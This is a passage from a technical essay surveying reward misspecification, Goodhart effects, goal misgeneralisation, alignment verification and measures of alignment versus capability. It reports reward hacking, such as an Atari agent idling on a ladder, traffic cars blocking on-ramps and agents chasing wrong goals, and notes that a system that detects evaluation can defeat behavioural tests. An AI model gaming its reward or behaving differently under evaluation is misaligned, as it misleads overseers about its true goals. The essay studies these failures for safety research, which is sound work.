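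Potential shaping also adds value to a reward function, but it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves, so an agent that stays put gains nothing from shaping. The mixture has no such subtraction, so an agent that stays in the middle state collects that state's value at every step.

A standard way of learning rewards can produce this mistake. It shows people pairs of short clips and assumes that they prefer the clip that contains more reward. But people may also prefer a clip because it leaves the agent close to the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge clips this way, and each pair compares two single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant. The result requires unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states. In the three-state example with q = 0.01, an agent trained on that reward adopts the worst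 policy for any M above about 1.01.

They cite a 2018 study in which agents learned Atari games from this kind of reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. Still, the example has two features that can serve as warning signs: a high reward that the agent can collect only rarely, and an easily repeated step towards it that is bad in itself.

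### Why the chosen policy jumps

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains such sudden changes with the geometry behind STARC's completeness. Each policy is a point, determined by how often it takes each step, and each reward function sets a direction. With finitely many states and actions, these points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and every corner is a policy that doesn't randomise.

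The best policy for a reward function is a point farthest in its direction, and at least one such point is always a corner. If we slowly turn the direction, the best corner stays the same for a while, then switches to another corner that may be far away.

In the three-state example, the shape is a triangle if we count only how often the agent is in each state. Its corners are the policies of staying in the common state, staying in the middle state and always moving on. Always moving on puts the agent at the goal only about 1% of the time, so the triangle is very flat. The person's reward points almost straight up, and the top corner, always moving on, is the farthest in that direction. If the reward tilts slightly towards the middle state, the corner for staying in the middle state becomes the farthest instead.

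The polytope has 100 corners, one for each option. The correlation between two utility functions is the cosine of the angle between their directions. The angle from the person's direction is 20 degrees for the near system and 160 degrees for the far system. But option 100 is still the farthest corner in the far system's direction, so the person loses no utility despite the wide gap.

The angle still limits the loss. Karwowski and colleagues prove a theorem about which pairs of policies two reward functions can rank differently if the angle between them is at most θ. Applied to the person's reward function, it implies that

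regret ≤ sin θ × (length of the person's direction) × (distance between the two policies' points).

For the 100 options, the length is 288.7 and the distance between any two corners is √2, so regret is at most 408 sin θ. This bound rules out the worst option if the angle is less than 14 degrees, which means a correlation above 0.970. EPIC's bound required a correlation of about 0.99985. The requirement gets stricter as the number of options grows, and with 1,000 options the correlation must be above 0.997.

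The polytope also helps to explain why the true return can rise at first and then fall during training. Suppose training starts from a policy in the interior and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it must turn to follow it, and the new direction may lower the true return. Later turns carry the same risk. Each unit of distance also adds no more proxy return than the one before.

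To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on proxies at various distances from the true reward, using small simulated environments that included grids, trees and random decision processes. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In a separate set of random decision processes, wider angles went with larger falls, but the correlation was only 0.29, so the angle alone was a weak predictor of the size of the fall.

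If we know an upper limit on the angle, we can stop training before the reward starts to fall under any reward function within that limit. In tests, this prevented every fall, but it also gave up a lot of improvement. Stopping early lost an average of about 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment.

In the discussion of the *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* post, one of its writers acknowledged that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, even though people usually see some more often than others. Two reward functions may therefore look close in ordinary use but be far apart by this measure. A commenter warned that training a language model is probably very different from climbing straight through a polytope. That objection applies to the path but not to the jumps between corners, which depend only on which policy is best.

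### What happens when a reward leaves something out

Designers may give a machine an accurate reward for some of the things people care about and leave out the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot with such a reward in a world with limited resources. The person wants more of every attribute of the world, but the robot's proxy reward includes only some of them.

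One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four amounts. No amount can go below 0, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the amounts start at 3, 3, 6.4 and 6.4, for a total of 18.8. The system maximises only revenue and engagement. This first raises the total to 20, when all four amounts are 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are 0, which leaves a total of 14.1.

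Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its proxy ends up at its minimum. The harm can be unlimited if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough and if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or extremely bad.

For example, suppose the person's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), x + y cannot exceed 0, and the robot maximises x. The person's utility is −2 when x and y are both 0, about −148 when x is 5 and y is −5, and about −22,000 when x is 10 and y is −10. The error is unbounded here, so the 2ε bound does not limit the loss.

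These results assume that the robot maximises the same proxy indefinitely. The loss disappears if the robot can hold every missing attribute constant, although it's hard to see how designers would ensure this for attributes they didn't think to mention. People can also update the proxy as the world changes, so that it always covers what matters most to them at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

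### Proxies that are right about ordinary behaviour

A proxy may be reliable in the situations its designers had in mind but fail when a policy is trained to maximise it. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Among human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed seems a sensible proxy. But cars trained to maximise it blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

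Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r, which must be positive, over the steps that a reference policy takes. If a new policy never takes a step that the reference policy wouldn't, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are improvements in average discounted reward per step over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the relevant reward under the reference policy. χ² is the ratio of how often the new policy takes each step to how often the reference policy takes it, averaged over the new policy's steps, minus 1. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on steps that the reference policy rarely takes.

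We can apply this to the near system, using a random choice among the 100 options as the reference. The system could choose at random from its few favourite options instead of always taking its top one. The table shows the gains converted back to the person's utilities.

| Number of favourites the system picks from | Guaranteed change for the person | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +16.2 | +24.0 |
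| 10 | +16.6 | +36.0 |
| 5 | +5.1 | +28.5 |
| 2 | −20.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −51.1 | −49.5 |

The system's utilities are the same in every row. The system helps when it optimises a little and does harm when it optimises fully, because under full optimisation its one serious error determines the whole result. The bound is almost exact in the last row.

*Correlated Proxies* uses the bound to design a penalty for departing from the reference policy. In theory, the penalty's strength should be proportional to √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition and penalty.

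The table below gives median true rewards from four of the five original tests; the fifth involved a language model. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
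| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all four environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but maximising it without a penalty did worse than the reference policy. Adding the penalty made it do better than the reference policy. The improvement was 84% of that from training on the true reward in the traffic simulator, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. These results use the best of several penalty strengths, which would be harder to choose without access to the true reward.

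The penalty has to depend on the situations a policy produces, since small changes in behaviour can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising only the differences between the two policies' doses gave no improvement over the reference policy.

### Where the errors lie

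For a real system, we would need to know how wrong its utilities are on the policies that optimisation can reach. Once the system has chosen a policy, regret depends on its errors about that policy and about the policy that is best for the person. Testers can run the chosen policy and have people judge the results, but they usually don't know which policy is best.

It is easier to find out whether the machine improves on a policy that people already use:

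true gain = machine's predicted gain − its overvaluation of the new policy + its overvaluation of the old one.

Testers can run both policies and measure all three terms on the same scale. For example, if the near system replaces a random choice, it predicts a gain of 49.5. But it overvalues its own choice by 100 and the random choice by 1, so the true change is 49.5 − 100 + 1 = −49.5.

This works only after the machine has chosen a policy, and running a dangerous policy could cause harm. Before training, testers would need to limit the errors on every policy that training might produce. Keeping the machine close to a familiar policy reduces the number of policies they must cover, but it may exclude the person's best policy.

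## How the answer depends on which decisions are counted

The far system picks the person's favourite from the full list of 100 options, but if option 100 is removed, it picks option 1. The person then gets 1 when they could have had 99, so regret rises from 0 to 98, the largest possible loss on that menu. If only option 1 is removed from the full list, the near system switches to option 100, and its regret falls from 99 to 0. Neither system's utility function changes.

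A regret score therefore depends on both the system and the set of decisions counted. The full list of 100 options is only one of more than 10³⁰ menus those options can form.

### Drawing menus at random

Suppose someone draws k of the 100 options at random, with every set of k equally likely, and the system picks from those. To work out the expected regret, we need the average smallest and largest numbers in a random draw. If we draw k different whole numbers from 1 to N, they split the range from 0 to N + 1 into k + 1 gaps of the same average size. The smallest number therefore averages (N + 1)/(k + 1), and the largest averages k(N + 1)/(k + 1).

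The near system loses value only if the menu includes option 1, which happens with probability k/100, because it then picks that option. The other k − 1 options come from the 99 above it, and the best of them is worth 100(k − 1)/k more than option 1 on average. Multiplying this by k/100 gives an expected regret of k − 1.

The far system loses nothing if the menu includes option 100. The menu lacks that option with probability (100 − k)/100, and the system then picks the worst of k options drawn from 1 to 99. The best of those options is worth 100(k − 1)/(k + 1) more than the worst on average, so the expected regret is (k − 1)(100 − k)/(k + 1).

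On average, a random choice is worth 50.5 and the best option on a menu of k options is worth 101k/(k + 1). The difference is 101(k − 1)/(2(k + 1)).

| Options on the menu | Near system | Random choice | Far system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 32.7 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 41.3 | 73.6 |
| 25 | 24.0 | 46.6 | 69.2 |
| 49 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| 50 | 49.0 | 48.5 | 48.0 |
| 75 | 74.0 | 49.2 | 24.3 |
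| 100 | 99.0 | 49.5 | 0 |

The near system does better on menus of up to 49 options, and the far system does better on menus of 50 or more. Random choice always scores exactly halfway between them, so the worse system at any given menu size also does worse than random choice.

On pairs, the near system's expected regret is 3/101 of the average difference between the two options, and the far system's is 98/101. These fractions are the squares of the two Pearson distances, 0.172 and 0.985. To see why, let u be the person's utility, and let s be 1 if the system prefers option i to option j and −1 if it prefers j. Then

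regret on the pair = ½[|uᵢ − uⱼ| − s(uᵢ − uⱼ)].

Summed over all pairs, the s terms add each option's utility once for every option the system ranks below it and subtract it once for every option the system ranks above it. The total therefore depends on the covariance between the person's utilities and the system's ranking. Because the person's utilities and both systems' utilities are evenly spaced, the correlation is the same whether it is computed from ranks or utilities, and the expected regret as a share of the average difference is (1 − ρ)/2. With unevenly spaced utilities, this formula would only be approximate.

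In this example, the utility gap predicts average regret very well when menus are small and random. It fails on large menus, where the system's choice depends on the few options it ranks highest. Each option added to a random menu raises the near system's expected regret by 1. Real menus are rarely random. A shop leaves out products that nobody should buy, and a more capable assistant may find options its user would never have thought of.

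### When it is rational to delegate everything

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when someone should hand decisions to an agent without being sure what it believes or wants. In their most demanding case, the person delegates every possible decision. This is rational if, for each decision, the person expects the agent's choice to be at least as good for them as any option they could pick themselves.

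Their Theorem 3.4 gives the exact condition. If the person, after learning the agent's beliefs and utilities, strictly prefers act a to act b, then the agent must also strictly prefer a to b. This must hold for every pair of acts and every combination of beliefs and utilities the agent might have.

The condition requires that once a person knows what the agent thinks and wants, they have no remaining objection to any of its preferences. The person and the agent don't have to agree beforehand. For example, someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather can delegate to a good forecaster, because they would adopt the forecast if they heard it.

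The proof is in an extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025). Suppose that if the agent turned out to have a certain set of beliefs and utilities, the person would prefer act *a* but the agent would choose act *b*. We can then build a decision between two new acts. If the agent has those beliefs and utilities, the first new act does *a* and the second does *b*. Otherwise, both do the same third thing. The person can lose but not gain by delegating this decision, so they shouldn't delegate it. The argument assumes that the person might face decisions built this way, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities.

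In the 100-option example, the person knows exactly what both systems value, so a single pair of options is enough to rule each one out. The near system fails on options 1 and 100, and the far system fails on options 1 and 99. If the decisions include gambles with known odds, the system has to rank every gamble as the person does, so its utility function must be a positive affine transformation of theirs. The first two views of misalignment therefore agree in this case, because a system has no regret on any menu of gambles only if it has no utility gap.

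A person who delegates only a limited class of decisions to an agent can tolerate much more disagreement with it. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet that costs x dollars and pays 1 dollar if it rains. The person thinks rain has a 50% chance. The agent, which shares the person's utilities, will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%. The person considers the agent badly underconfident and is sure that it will rain if the estimate is 60% and stay dry if the estimate is 40%.

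| Price of the bet | Expected gain, choosing alone | Expected gain, delegating |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | $0 | $0 |

Delegating is never worse, whatever the price of the bet, even though the agent and the person can disagree. If the agent forecasts a 60% chance of rain and the bet costs $0.90, it refuses, while a person who heard this forecast would be certain of rain and want to accept. The disagreement does no harm because the person doesn't hear the forecast before deciding, and so would also have refused.

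If the decisions also include a bet at $0.90 that goes ahead only if the agent says 60%, the person expects to gain $0.05 by accepting it, but the agent would refuse. The person can then no longer delegate every decision to the agent. The proof uses spliced decisions of this kind.

The rain bet involves a disagreement about beliefs, but differences in values can be harmless in the same way. For example, the near system's differences are harmless when option 1 is unavailable.

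### Scoring a system before the decisions are known

People usually have to choose a system before they know exactly what they will ask of it. Herrmann and colleagues therefore average over the decisions the person expects. Each decision is whether to accept a gamble or refuse it for a value of 0. The expected loss is the average amount lost on bad gambles accepted, plus the average amount missed on good gambles refused. This is regret measured against someone who knows how every gamble will turn out. If the person and the agent would face the same gambles, the person should delegate when the agent's expected loss is no higher than their own.

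In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get 0. She always opens it, for an average of 2. Bob can first rule out one of the values that the box doesn't contain, but he also has a bias. He values opening at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, and still values leaving the box shut at 0. (The constant affects his choice because it applies to only one of the two options.)

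With no bias, Bob's extra information would raise Alice's average to 2.33. The bias lowers it to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. The margin is small, since her expected loss is 1.67 and Bob's is 1.75.

An agent may also face different gambles from the person, because it can do things the person can't. Herrmann and colleagues call this its reach. For these cases they use a net score, the expected loss minus the expected gain from correct decisions, and a lower score is better.

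This score can favour the wrong choice, as another of their examples shows by accident. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and Alice would never open it herself. Bob can again rule out one value, but he values each amount at the square root of its size, keeping its sign. His choices earn her an average of $22.92, compared with $29.17 if he shared her utilities. So his different values cost her money, but delegating is still worthwhile if it's free. In the example, however, she pays him $50. The net score still favours delegation, but even if she pays only when he opens the box, she loses $2.08 on average and would do better to leave every box shut.

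This happens because the score, as calculated in the examples, equals the value of the gambles refused minus the value of those accepted. When both people face the same gambles at the same prices, the two values add up to the same total for each person, so the lowest score goes with the highest payoff. A fee changes that total, and so can a difference in which gambles each person can reach. Comparing expected payoffs directly avoids the problem.

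That comparison still supports the paper's point about reach. In a third example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and utilities, but Alice can choose from three boxes and Bob from those three plus two better ones. Her average payoff is 0.67 if she chooses and 1.9 if he does. Even an agent trying to hurt her would be worth using if its worst option was better for her than her own best.

The near system shows how reach and misalignment trade off. Suppose the person can find only two random options without help, and so gets 67.3 on average by picking the better one. If the system finds k random options and picks one, the person gets

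101k/(k + 1) − (k − 1).

The person's expected value from delegating is highest, at 82.9, when the system finds nine options. Delegating beats choosing alone when the system finds between 3 and 31 options. Beyond 31, the growing chance of finding option 1 outweighs the benefit of a wider search. If the system finds all 100 options, the person gets 1.

### Which questions can certify agreement

Someone who doesn't know what decisions lie ahead might prefer to examine the system's values directly. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest test that would do this. They count a robot as aligned within ε if, starting from any state, its policy is worth at most ε less to the person than the best policy. This limits regret in every state, so good results in common states can't make up for a bad result in a rare one.

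The first case has one environment and a robot that acts optimally for some weighted sum of known features. In every state, the tester compares each action that is best for the person with each action that isn't, and calculates the difference in their expected feature totals. The robot passes if its weights favour the better action in every comparison. Ties have to count as failures, because a robot with weights of 0 would tie on every comparison and might do anything.

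| What the tester can ask for | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | At most one per feature |
| Its values for chosen states and actions | At most d + 1 per feature, if an action can lead to at most d states |
| Its preferences between pairs of runs | Grows only logarithmically with the precision needed |
| Samples of its actions | No finite number is enough for certainty |

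The last row is a problem for anyone who tests a system only by watching it. A robot that chooses at random between a right action and a wrong one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row. Taking more samples lowers that chance but can't eliminate it.

A few good questions can still reveal a lot. In one grid, reaching the goal adds 50 points, each step on land subtracts 1 and each step in water subtracts 50. It is enough to ask whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking on land, and whether it would rather walk on land than in water.

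To certify agreement across many environments, Brown and colleagues assume that the tester can build any environment and ask for the robot's whole policy in it. Their Theorem 2 shows that testing two environments is then enough to certify agreement in all environments with the same states and the same reward for the person, even if the actions and transitions differ.

The method resembles the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam used to measure the value of Bangkok. It rescales the person's rewards so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. In every other state, the robot chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. If the person values a state at r, the gamble's chance of reaching the best state is r − δ in one environment and r + δ in the other, where δ = ε(1 − γ)/2. With r = 0.75 and δ = 0.01, the robot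 should refuse a 74% chance and accept a 76% chance.

If the robot answers correctly for every state, its rescaled rewards are all within δ of the person's. The bound from Tětek and colleagues limits regret to 2δ/(1 − γ), which is ε. The near and far systems would both fail this test on all 98 options between 1 and 100. Each values options 1 and 100 more than any of the others, so each would accept gambles it should refuse.

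The two-question test is longer than it sounds, since each policy includes a choice for every state. With 100 states, the tester has to check 196 choices. The tester must also know the person's reward in every state and set δ for the largest discount factor that the test should cover. A robot that is indifferent between all states could pass by breaking its ties the right way, so the tester has to rule out indifference separately. The robot's answers must also reflect what it would do outside the test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioural evidence can't establish this if a system can tell when someone is evaluating it.

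Brown and colleagues also tried a less idealised test in a driving simulator. A simulated person gave 100 preferences between pairs of runs, and the researchers discarded redundant questions. One of the tests this produced had six questions and correctly classified every reward function in their evaluation. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

The assumption of a single known reward function is strong. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) replaces that function with a distribution of requirements and examines what a random sample of them can certify. The sample supports conclusions about the distribution, but it can't reveal a requirement the distribution leaves out.

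### Equal behaviour in training, different behaviour afterwards

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the intended one. As *CoinRun* (2023) defines it, the agent acts as if it were maximising the same wrong reward function in training and afterwards, but its behaviour looks like maximising the right one only in training. The far system does this when option 100 disappears, and so does the machine that agreed with its user about A but ranked B and C in the wrong order.

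Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the first experimental examples in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the game CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

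They found similar behaviour in a game where an agent collects keys and earns rewards for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which behaviour is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices were consistent with the rewards it had earned in training, so regret in training could not have predicted which one it would choose.

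Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained 96 of these agents a second time, some with the same target and the rest with a different one. They tested each agent in mazes that contained two objects, running 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

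The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a larger difference in scores meaning a stronger preference. When they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

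The scores also depended on the agent's training history. The agent was still drawn to features of the first target after training on the second, and when the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change its final preferences considerably. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although colour had mattered more with the yellow gem.

These results support the first view in one respect: the agents had something like a utility function that carried over to new menus, and the researchers learned more from measuring it than from the agents' success in training. But they measured it by offering new menus and watching what the agents chose, so testers who never varied the menu would have learned little about it.

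### Average regret or worst-case regret

Over pairs of options, average regret is much lower for the near system (1.0) than for the far system (32.7), but worst-case regret is almost the same for both.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compares average and worst-case regret as training objectives. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong goal leads to bad behaviour in only a share α of training levels. Pursuing that goal then lowers an agent's average return by at most α. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best average return, it may stop at this agent when α ≤ ε. The agent could then fail badly in deployment if the wrong goal and the intended one differ in most levels there.

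Suppose training instead finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. An ideal policy would have no regret on any level, so this one has at most ε on each. Its average regret is therefore at most ε for any mixture of those levels, including mixtures that never occurred in training.

Practical methods only partly achieve this guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. Methods that trained more often on levels where regret seemed high needed only 1%. The most powerful method worked even when the cheese was elsewhere in 1 in 100,000 levels, but it relied on an algorithm that calculated the best possible return for each level. In a game with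 keys and chests, the same method with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training because the estimates led it to train on the wrong levels.

Average regret is the right measure when testers know how often each kind of decision will come up. A person's utilities already reflect how bad each outcome is, so under expected utility, disasters need no extra weight. But rare disasters may not appear in a sample. If 300 random tests reveal no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That rate may be acceptable if a failure wastes a few minutes, but not if it kills someone.

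Worst-case regret makes more sense when the probabilities are unknown or someone can manipulate them. An attacker who discovers the near system's weakness will put option 1 on every menu.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) explains an advantage of using regret rather than utility to define the worst case. In some situations, every policy does equally badly. The lowest utility will always come from these situations, which can't be used to tell which policy is better. Their regret is 0, so a search for high regret ignores them.

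Minimising the largest regret isn't always cautious. Suppose a careful plan is worth 10 in bad times and 20 in good times, and a bold plan is worth 0 in bad times and 100 in good times. The careful plan's largest regret is 80 and the bold plan's is 10, so this rule picks the bold plan. Someone who expected bad times would have picked the careful plan and been better protected if they came. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the rule can give up protection in the worst scenario for gains in the best one. A person who mainly wants to avoid ruin should therefore also set a minimum acceptable result.

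Uncertainty about what the person wants calls for a different worst case, taken over possible reward functions. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* collects many reward functions that fit an expert's demonstrations well, then trains a policy to keep its largest regret across them low. The policy is meant to do the task acceptably under any plausible reading of the demonstrations, even if it isn't optimal under any of them.

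All of these worst cases depend on which possibilities the tester includes. The search for high regret couldn't correct the mouse's goal when every available level had the cheese in the corner and the search couldn't create other levels. Worst-case regret requires only a list of decisions, while average regret also requires a weight for each kind. A decision missing from the list affects neither measure.

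## Can a loss be put down to wrong goals rather than poor ability?

A system can fail a person because it has the wrong goals or because it is bad at achieving them. So far, the near and far systems have always found the option they rate highest. Suppose instead that all 100 options are available, but a system examines only k of them, drawn at random, and picks the one it rates highest. A larger k means more ability. We still measure regret from 100, the best result the person could have had. For comparison, we use a well-meaning system that has exactly the person's utilities and also examines only k random options.

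Examining k random options amounts to having a random menu of k. The well-meaning system therefore gets the person the best option on such a menu, worth 101k/(k + 1) on average. Subtracting the near system's expected regret on these menus, k − 1, gives the person's expected result under that system:

1 + k(100 − k)/(k + 1).

The same subtraction for the far system gives

k + (100 − k)/(k + 1).

| Options examined | Well-meaning system | Near system | Far system |
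|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 34.7 |
| 9 | 90.9 | 82.9 | 18.1 |
| 25 | 97.1 | 73.1 | 27.9 |
| 50 | 99.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

A system that examines only one option has no choice to make, so its goals don't matter. As the number of options grows, the near system improves up to nine options and then gets worse. The far system gets worse up to nine and then improves.

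Regret is a poor guide to motives here, because weak search makes the well-meaning system look bad and hides most of what is wrong with the near system. A well-meaning system that examines four options gets the person 80.8 on average, so its regret is 19.2. The near system's regret with nine options is lower, at 17.1, even though it would choose the person's worst option whenever that option was among the nine.

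### Two ways to split the same loss

To find how much of the near system's 17.1 comes from its goals, we can start with a system that has the right goals and examines everything, which gets 100, and then change one thing at a time. The answer depends on what we change first.

| System, examining nine options | Changed first | Loss from goals | Loss from ability | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
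| Near | Goals | 99 | −81.9 | 17.1 |
| Near | Ability | 8.0 | 9.1 | 17.1 |
| Far | Goals | 0 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Far | Ability | 72.8 | 9.1 | 81.9 |

If we change the goals first, we measure how much the person would lose if a system with those goals could examine every option. For the near system, that loss is 99. Limiting its search to nine options then raises the person's result from 1 to 82.9, so the loss from ability is negative.

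If we change ability first, we measure the loss from the wrong goals at the system's present ability. Someone who corrected the near system's goals without changing its search would gain 8.0.

The split depends on which cause we count first because the two interact. Wrong goals alone cause a loss of 99 and limited search alone causes a loss of 9.1, but together they cause a loss of 17.1 rather than the sum, 108.1. We could average the two orders, as the Shapley value does in game theory, and attribute 53.5 to goals and −36.4 to ability. Those numbers add up to 17.1, but they don't answer either question. It seems better to report the results for all four combinations of right or wrong goals and full or limited search.

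A developer can also use these results to decide what to repair. Improving only the near system's search would be disastrous, but correcting its goals and then improving its search helps at both steps. If the far system will only ever face the full list, it just needs a better search.

### Measuring goals and ability separately

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) measure goals and ability separately in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, instead of dividing up the regret. In a delegation game, several people (principals) each hand their choices to a machine (an agent), and each agent's choice can affect everyone's results.

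To measure how well an agent's goals match its principal's, they standardise both utility functions. They subtract a central value, such as the mean, and divide by the length of what remains, so a positive affine transformation of either function makes no difference. Individual alignment is then

IA = 1 − ½ × distance between the standardised functions.

The measure is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have exactly opposite ones. For this to work, standardising and measuring distance must use the same kind of length, and it must be strictly convex, as ordinary straight-line length is. If we used the size of the largest entry as the length, the utilities (−1, 0, 1) would be 2 away from their opposite, (1, 0, −1), but also 2 away from (1, 1, −1), which isn't their opposite.

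Sourbut and colleagues use the mean and straight-line length in their experiments, so individual alignment equals 1 minus the Pearson distance. The near system scores 0.828 and the far system scores 0.015.

They considered counting only the outcomes that self-interested agents would bring about, but decided against it because those outcomes depend on ability. A measure of goals based on them would change whenever ability did. Everitt and Hutter's inequality relating true value, the agent's own success and misalignment has this problem because it averages over the agent's own behaviour.

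Individual capability measures how well an agent does by its own utility function, given what the other agents do:

IC = (own expected utility − lowest available) / (highest available − lowest available).

With nine options to examine, the near system's expected score is 91.9 on its own scale of 2 to 101, so its capability is (91.9 − 2)/(101 − 2), or 0.91. The far system and the well-meaning system also have a capability of 0.91, so the measure gives the same result for systems that search equally well, whatever their goals.

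| | Alignment | Result at capability 0.91 | Result at capability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning system | 1 | 90.9 | 100 |
| Near system | 0.828 | 82.9 | 1 |
| Far system | 0.015 | 18.1 | 100 |

These two scores can distinguish a system with poor ability from one with the wrong goals, which regret can't do. But they don't determine the person's result, because they don't show which options the system is wrong about.

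### When several agents interact

Sourbut and colleagues add two collective measures for cases with more than one agent. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road, and their passengers have their own preferences.

| First car, second car | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
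| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The first car's alignment with its passenger is 1/3 and the second car's is 5/6. (For easier arithmetic, this example uses the largest single difference as the distance, so the guarantee about opposite preferences doesn't hold for it.)

Collective alignment compares each agent's standardised utilities with a combined function for the group, giving more weight to agents whose utilities vary more. The two cars have a collective alignment of 1/3, because each car's utility is highest when it has the motorway to itself.

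Collective capability measures how far agents overcome their conflicting interests. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two selfish cars both take it and get a total of 6. They would get a total of 8 if they split up. A collective capability of 0.5 means they reach at least 7, halfway between the two totals. In general, the lower end of the range is the worst result that agents with the given individual capabilities might settle on.

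The passengers may still lose a lot. The cars get 8 whichever of them takes the motorway, but the passengers get 6 in one case and 10 in the other. If the cars get exactly 7, the passengers fall between 0.875 and 4.5 short of their best total, depending on how the cars divide the roads.

Perfect scores for individual alignment and both kinds of capability guarantee that the result is Pareto optimal for the principals, but not that it maximises their total utility. An agent can have exactly the same preferences as its principal but a different utility scale. A group that maximises the agents' total utility may then give some principals more weight than they have in the principals' own total. To guarantee the highest total for the principals, the agents' scales must also be in the same proportion to one another as the principals' scales.

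### The bounds and experiments

For one person and one agent, the main bound of Sourbut and colleagues reduces to

regret ≤ r × (agent's own utility from the person's best option − agent's own expected utility) + 4Km(1 − IA).

Here m is the length of the person's utilities after subtracting the mean, r converts the agent's units into the person's, and K depends on the kind of length used (it is 1 for straight-line length). The last term arises because the two standardised functions can't differ by more than 2K(1 − IA) on any option, and that difference can count twice, as in the earlier bounds.

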